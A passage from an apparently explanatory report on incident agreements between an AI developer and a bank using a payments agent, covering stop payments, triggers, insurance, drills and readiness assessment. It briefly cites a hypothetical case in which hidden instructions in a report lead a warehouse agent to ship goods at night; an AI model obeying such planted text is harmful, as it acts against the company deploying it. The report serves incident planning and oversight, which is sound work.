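The developer should also pay when the bank stops the agent, not at the start of the year. If the bank already had the money, it would have the same reason as before to ignore the alarm. An hourly rate would work well. For a stop of 20 working hours, $150,000 comes to $7,500 an hour. The bank would still bear $2,500 of its $10,000 hourly cost, so it would want to resume as soon as it safely could.

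A developer that can suspend the bank through its own API may see no reason to pay, because standard terms let it suspend customers without paying them. The bank can argue that free suspensions let the developer ignore the $200,000 that each one costs the bank, and that a charge would make it take some of that cost into account. If another company hosts the model, or if the developer's terms don't cover a malfunction, the developer needs the bank's cooperation and has a more obvious reason to pay.

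Paying for a fallback instead could also help. With staff trained to approve payments by hand, a stop would be cheap enough for the bank to act on the weaker alarm without being paid to do so.

### Why each company would misstate its costs

These calculations use figures that the companies keep private. If the developer reimbursed whatever the bank said it needed, the bank would exaggerate. If they bargained during an incident, the bank might demand $1m and the developer might insist that it could afford only $100,000. They could then fail to agree to stop the agent, even though stopping it would benefit both, and it would keep paying forged invoices.

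Better negotiators would not remove the problem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. If it is uncertain beforehand whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that every mutually beneficial sale takes place without a subsidy from an outsider. Here, the developer is in effect the buyer, and the item is the bank's agreement to stop.

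A fixed schedule avoids the worst of this. The companies agree on the rate before anyone knows when the alarm will go off, and nobody can renegotiate it during an incident. They still have reasons to bluff when they set the rate, but a delay then doesn't leave a faulty agent running. They could base the rate on the cost of past outages. An auditor could check that cost without showing the developer the bank's accounts.

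The price will sometimes be wrong. If a stop on payday cost the bank $400,000, the bank would need about $313,000 to stop after the weaker alarm, so it would refuse the usual $150,000, even though the developer would willingly have paid the higher amount. A separate payday rate would fix this case, but a long list of special rates would bring back the haggling. The developer could instead offer two contracts, one with higher payments for stops and higher fees, and let each customer choose whichever suits its costs.

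### Protecting honest mistakes and charging for inaction

Even with a payment, an employee may hesitate to stop the agent for fear of a lawsuit if the alarm proves false. The agreement should therefore protect any company that stops the agent in good faith. To avoid arguments about motives, it can define good faith by facts both companies can check: a trigger occurred, the company took only a permitted action, and it sent the required message. A developer that suspended the bank to gain an advantage in a fee dispute would fail this test.

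Anthropic's disclaimer of liability for suspensions already protects Anthropic, whether or not an agreed trigger has occurred. Complete protection with no payment would also make the developer less careful about false alarms, because it would bear only part of their total cost to the two companies. The scheduled payment makes the developer bear more of that cost without anyone having to prove fault. The contract should place these payments outside the general liability cap. Otherwise, two stops at $150,000 each could use up a $300,000 cap.

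The companies could also agree on charges for failing to act. A $150,000 charge for refusing to stop after the weaker alarm would influence the bank as much as a $150,000 payment for stopping, but the bank would bear the cost instead of the developer. A charge also gives the bank a reason to conceal the alarm, while a payment gives it a reason to report alarms, including dubious ones. The payment is therefore safer when the bank controls the records, as long as the developer can check them. A charge works better for duties that are easy to verify, such as answering the emergency line within 15 minutes.

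Courts may refuse to enforce an excessive charge. California law, which governs both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for most customers outside Europe, generally upholds a fixed sum for a breach unless the amount was unreasonable when the parties signed, so the companies should keep a record of how they reached the figure.

Automating the agreed response removes the decision, and with it the temptation to break the promise. When the trigger occurs, the bank's software can hold payments and credit the agreed sum to the bank's next invoice. The bank could still switch the software off, so the software should alert the developer if that happens. Unforeseen cases require discretion, so the companies should automate only the brief hold, which costs $10,000 an hour, and let a person decide on anything longer.

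### Insurance and competition law

Insurance may cover less of an AI incident than the bank expects. Legal 500 advises companies to check their cyber and professional liability policies for exclusions that mention AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

The incident plan creates its own gaps in insurance cover. Business interruption cover often begins only after a waiting period of several hours, so it may not pay for a short stop. Some policies cover only an actual failure or attack, so the insurer might reject a claim for a precautionary stop after a false alarm. Liability policies often exclude sums that a company owes only because it promised them in a contract, which could include the developer's payment to the bank. An insurer that compensates the bank may want to sue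 the developer to recover the money, so a promise by the bank not to sue could put its cover at risk. Both companies should show the draft agreement to their insurers before signing.

An alternative is *parametric* insurance, which pays a fixed sum when a measurable event occurs, such as a hurricane above a certain wind speed. A policy that paid when the alarm went off would suit a plan built on triggers. But insurers would need a record of how often such alarms go off, and few companies have one for AI agents.

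Competition law is less of a concern for an agreement between a supplier and its customer than for one between rivals. The risk grows when several banks use the same developer. If warnings about faults also revealed the banks' prices, costs or payment volumes, the banks could learn each other's plans through the developer. Developers could also be fixing a price if they agreed on a common payment per stop, or organising a boycott if they agreed to cut off a customer together.

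The companies can reduce these risks by limiting warnings to technical facts and each deciding independently whether to stop. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Their statement was about attacks, so it gives less reassurance about ordinary malfunctions.

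### Harm to outsiders

The shared threshold of 6.7% is based only on what the bank and developer would lose. Suppose a serious fault would also cost suppliers, employees and others $8m that neither company would have to repay. The total loss would be $20m, and the threshold would fall to 4% ($800,000 / $20m). Even the bank's own estimate of 4.3% after the weaker alarm would then justify a stop.

Stopping can also hurt outsiders. If late wages and unpaid invoices cost them $400,000 per stop, the total cost would rise to $1.2m and the threshold to 6%. The bank's estimate would then no longer justify a stop, though the developer's would. To protect the public, the companies therefore have to make stops less harmful, not just more frequent, for instance by paying wages from the fallback before anything else.

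Payments between the two companies don't solve this problem, because the people who would be harmed are not part of the bargain. The bank bears some of their losses. For example, a supplier whose money went to a fraudster can normally still demand payment of its invoice, and the bank's $2m should already include that. But an employee who misses a rent payment because wages arrived late may recover nothing. OpenAI's agreement states that it gives outsiders no rights, so they would have to rely on the general law.

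The bank and the developer could count these losses when they set their triggers, and could promise to compensate people quickly after a mistake. Competition may discourage both measures, because they cost money and a cheaper rival might skip them. Regulators can require every company to bear such costs, but few current legal duties would apply to the bank's agent. The companies' promise not to sue each other doesn't bind anyone else, so employees and suppliers keep whatever claims the law gives them, even if both companies followed the plan exactly.

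## Rehearsing the plan and checking that it works

A contract can give the bank and the developer good reasons to follow their plan, but they won't know whether they can carry it out until they try. Few organisations rehearse their plans. CIO Talk Network's *Rehearsing the AI Incident* cites a survey of more than 1,800 security professionals, in which only 8% said their company regularly ran AI incident drills and nearly two thirds said it had never run one. These figures are only a rough guide, because the article promotes a workshop on such drills and does not name the survey.

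No published standard appears to cover tests between a developer and a deployer. The tests below adapt ordinary cybersecurity practice, and their figures are illustrative.

### From phone calls to full exercises

A contact check is the easiest test to run. Once a week, without warning, one company calls the other's emergency number and times how long it takes to reach someone authorized to order a pause. The caller should sometimes try the backup number instead.

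Live tests show whether the technical controls work. The bank can set up a copy of its agent that moves small sums between the bank's own accounts. Testers revoke the copy's credentials halfway through a payment and see whether it can still pay through an open session. They also schedule a payment and check that the hold stops it. To test a rollback, the developer restores the previous model for this copy, and the bank checks that the agent's current instructions still work with that model. A copy may not share all the real agent's connections, so once or twice a year the bank should revoke the real agent's credentials on a quiet day and have staff approve payments for half a day.

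In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an incident and the participants talk through what they would do. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* reports that Howard Foard of the consultancy Booz Allen first asks clients why they want an exercise, and looks for measurable objectives. CYGNVS, an incident response company, recommends setting the criteria for success beforehand and adding obstacles such as failed tools. The bank and the developer might aim to stop the agent within 15 minutes of a trigger, even if one duty officer is unreachable.

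In the exercise, a facilitator from neither company should give the developer's and deployer's teams different private information and let them communicate only through the channels in the agreement. If both teams receive the same facts, the exercise leaves out their main difficulty, which is that each company knows things the other doesn't. Afterwards, the facilitator can check whether an important fact stayed hidden or a team revealed something confidential, such as another customer's name.

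Some exercises should involve an agent that is working properly. Otherwise, the teams will learn to stop the agent every time, and the companies won't find out how often their teams would stop one needlessly.

### The payments agent, minute by minute

The exercise begins at 14:00 on a Tuesday. The bank's team knows that a client's wage payments must go out by 17:00, and that staff verified a new supplier this morning but have not yet added it to the supplier list. The developer's team knows that two other customers on the same version have reported misdirected payments this week, one fewer than its own trigger requires. Only the facilitator knows that the agent is accepting forged invoices and that the bank's duty officer is stuck in a lift. One of the consultants in Hurley's article suggests the lift as an obstacle.

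| Time | What happens | Clause exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent approves a third payment in an hour to an account missing from the list. The bank's software holds the three payments, messages the developer and calls the bank's duty officer, who does not answer. | |
| 14:04 | The developer acknowledges the message and calls the duty officer, without success. The backup number belongs to someone who has left the bank. | Emergency contacts |
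| 14:15 | The developer's team cannot agree whether its 15-minute wait began with the software's call or its own. | Time limit for the lead |
| 14:19 | The developer pauses the bank's access. The bank's software holds all the agent's payments. | |
| 14:23 | The duty officer calls back. She says only two of the accounts count, because staff have verified the third supplier, and wants access restored before the wages are due. The developer refuses. | Definition of the trigger |
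| 14:48 | The bank has phoned the other two suppliers, and one says it never changed its account. The bank revokes the agent's credentials and calls in the fallback staff. | |
| 15:00 | The staff cannot open the supplier records. Their software signs in with the credentials that the bank has just revoked. | Fallback |
| 15:40 | The bank issues a new login. | |
| 16:40 | The staff start approving payments, beginning with the wages. | |
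| 16:55 | The wages leave the bank, five minutes before the deadline. | |

The plan still worked despite the unanswered call, because the developer could act alone. But at the earlier loss rate of $200,000 an hour, the four-minute disagreement could cost about $13,000. Under the agreement, the time limit should start with the first call to the lead, whether a person or software makes it. A contact check would have shown that the backup number didn't work.

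The disputed alarm shows that "verified supplier list" is too vague. If the bank is right that the third account doesn't count, no trigger has occurred. The developer could then lose its protection for stopping the agent in good faith, and the bank could lose its payment for the stop. The companies can avoid this dispute by defining the term as the list in the bank's software when the agent approved the payment.

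The developer could also have mentioned the two other customers' reports without naming anyone, but the bank's automatic message didn't include a question about other customers. The bank should add one.

The fallback clause specified the staff and how quickly they would start, but not the logins they needed, so they started 52 minutes late. Each hour without the fallback costs the bank an extra $8,000, so the delay cost about $6,900. If the fallback had stayed broken, the bank's action threshold would have risen from 2% to 10%, and the bank would have wanted to restart the agent after one successful test instead of two.

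After a break, the facilitator moves the clock forward and gives the teams test results, so that they also practise deciding whether to restart the agent. In this example, the teams let it make small payments again at 15:00 on Friday.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Result in this exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | From the first message or call to a reply from someone who may order a pause | Developer 4 minutes, bank 23 minutes |
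| Time to first containment | From the trigger to the first action that stops a loss; record separately when the agent can no longer pay anyone | Under a minute for the three payments, 19 minutes for the rest |
| Missed stops | Faulty agents that nobody stopped before an agreed loss | 0 of 1 |
| False stops | Healthy agents that somebody stopped | Not tested |
| Time to restart | From the trigger to the agent's next live payment | 73 hours |

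The companies should look at their slowest response times as well as the average. If someone answers nine calls in two minutes each and the tenth in an hour, the average is under eight minutes, even though the hour's delay could do serious harm.

### How little a few exercises prove

A plan that fails in one incident out of ten would still pass four exercises in a row about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so four successes are weak evidence that a plan is reliable.

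The 3 / *n* rule of thumb used for the agent's restart is too rough for so few trials. If *n* exercises all succeed, the highest failure rate *q* that remains plausible at 95% confidence comes from this equation:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

For four exercises, *q* is 53%, which means that a plan that fails about half the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all four. The companies would need 29 successes in a row to show that the failure rate was below 10%. At four exercises a year, that would take more than seven years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

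Even these figures are optimistic, since people who know they are in an exercise are probably more alert than on an ordinary night. Exercises also can't show whether the bank's 1% or the developer's 5% is the better estimate of the chance of a serious fault, because the facilitator decides when a fault occurs.

Tests that are easy to repeat provide more evidence about the parts they cover. A year of weekly contact checks with no failures would suggest that fewer than 6% of calls go unanswered. Exercises are more useful for finding mistakes than for certifying that a plan works, since one call is enough to show that a backup number is out of service.

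### Exercises so far

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI exercise with industry in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours working through a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They looked for ways to share information and improve their response plans. Developers and suppliers took part, as the title of Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) indicates.

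A second exercise came closer to testing both sides of an incident agreement. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, it tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA published the finished playbook, which mainly guides voluntary information sharing, in January 2025. CISA did not disclose the first exercise's scenario, and no response times from either exercise appear to be public. Both exercises focused on security incidents, so they reveal little about how to respond to failures that involve no attacker, such as a model misreading invoices.

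Three recent exercises support the case for agreeing on triggers beforehand. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members facing cyberattacks by criminals who used a fictional model, FlowGPT. Without clear thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them. Since the participants were government officials, the sessions did not test how a developer and its customers would work together.

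British banks and regulators are planning more exercises. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider in October. Financial authorities have scheduled an exercise on simultaneous AI incidents for December, and the Bank of England will include advanced AI in its 2027 resilience test. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* reports that the G7's finance ministries and central banks have also agreed to hold exercises, which may include private financial institutions.

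Developers also rehearse internally. OpenAI says its teams work through possible incidents, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. But there appear to be no public results from any 2026 exercise that included both a model's developer and a company using the model.

### Japan's test of readiness

A company can also look for gaps without staging an incident. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) assesses an AI system on two qualities. "Observability" is how well responders can follow the system's decisions, internal state and data. "Controllability" is how well they can limit the harm, preferably by isolating the faulty part instead of shutting everything down. Together, these place the system in one of four categories. The table applies the categories to the bank's agent.

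| Category | Can responders see the problem? | Can they control it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | The bank sees payments to unknown accounts and can revoke the agent's credentials |
| Limited control | Yes | No | Three customers report a fault to the developer, but a cloud company runs the model |
| Limited observation | No | Yes | The bank can stop its agent but cannot see other customers' reports |
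| Unmanaged | No | No | The bank runs downloaded weights, and the developer can neither see nor stop the agent |

In one of the institute's hypothetical cases, hidden instructions in a report cause a warehouse's AI agent to ship goods at night. The developer says the model is working normally, the provider says it received an unexpected command, and the company using the agent cannot find the cause. Each of the three companies might have passed a review of its own systems.

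The bank and the developer should therefore assess themselves separately for every trigger. They need at least one company that can see the event, one that can stop the harm, and a tested way for the first to alert the second. The institute's method, which it calls a conceptual framework, sets no numerical pass mark, so two assessors could put the same system in different categories.

### Scoring developers' published procedures

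Before signing, a bank can check what a developer has publicly promised to do in an incident. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). One researcher scored each area first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

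Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nvidia scored highest on incident and escalation procedures, at 75%, because it promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Anthropic, xAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 50% on these procedures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. xAI described its responses in more detail than most, but lost marks because it left every step to its own discretion.

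These scores measure companies' written policies, not how well they respond to incidents. A developer with a good emergency team and a brief policy could score poorly. The policies concern catastrophic risks, so even Nvidia's 75% doesn't show that it would answer a bank's call about misdirected payments. Some scores may be out of date, since Anthropic replaced the assessed version of its policy in February 2026. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's policy. A bank could use the scores to decide what to ask a developer, starting with whether its drills include customers.

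### Revising the triggers

The bank and the developer should agree on changes within two weeks of an exercise or incident. They can immediately correct unclear wording, such as a rule that doesn't specify which supplier list counts, but should have more evidence before changing a number. One false alarm does not justify raising the trigger from three payments to four. With a 10% action threshold, the bank breaks even if one stop in ten is necessary, so it can accept nine false alarms for each real fault. With the cheaper fallback and a 2% threshold, it can accept 49.

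To compare two versions of a trigger, the companies can run both on the same past payments and planted forgeries. They should choose the version with the lower total cost of missed faults and unnecessary stops, even if it raises more alarms.

Unlike a rehearsal, a real incident involves a fault that nobody designed. Afterwards, the two companies should search their records for the earliest sign of the fault, then check how often the same sign appeared in previous months when nothing was wrong. If it was rare, it could become a new trigger. They should do the same after a near miss, even if the bank lost no money.

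Both companies should have to approve a permanent change to a trigger, and the old trigger should remain in force until they do. To provide some protection while they negotiate, either company could tighten a trigger alone for two weeks if that trigger leads only to a mild action, such as requiring human approval of large payments.

### When an update should force a review

A model update can make a trigger unreliable even if nobody changes the contract. Suppose the new version processes invoices from new suppliers faster, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%. The bank would then no longer want to stop when the alarm went off, unless it had the cheaper fallback or a payment from the developer.

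| Change | What to do before it affects live payments |
|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | Replay past payments and forged invoices, measure the false-alarm rate again and test a rollback |
| New tool or higher payment limit | Recalculate the possible loss, test revocation and repeat the tabletop exercise |
| New host or data terms | Check who can see the logs and who can stop the model |
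| New duty officers or fallback staff | Run a contact check and a half-day of manual approvals |

For example, if a higher payment limit doubled the bank's possible loss to $4m, a stop costing $200,000 would be worthwhile at a 5% chance of a fault instead of 10%, so the bank might want a trigger that goes off sooner.

The developer should give the bank perhaps 14 days' notice of a new version and keep the old one available while the bank tests it. If an urgent security repair can't wait that long, or an update arrives without notice, the bank should require staff approval for large payments until the tests are complete.
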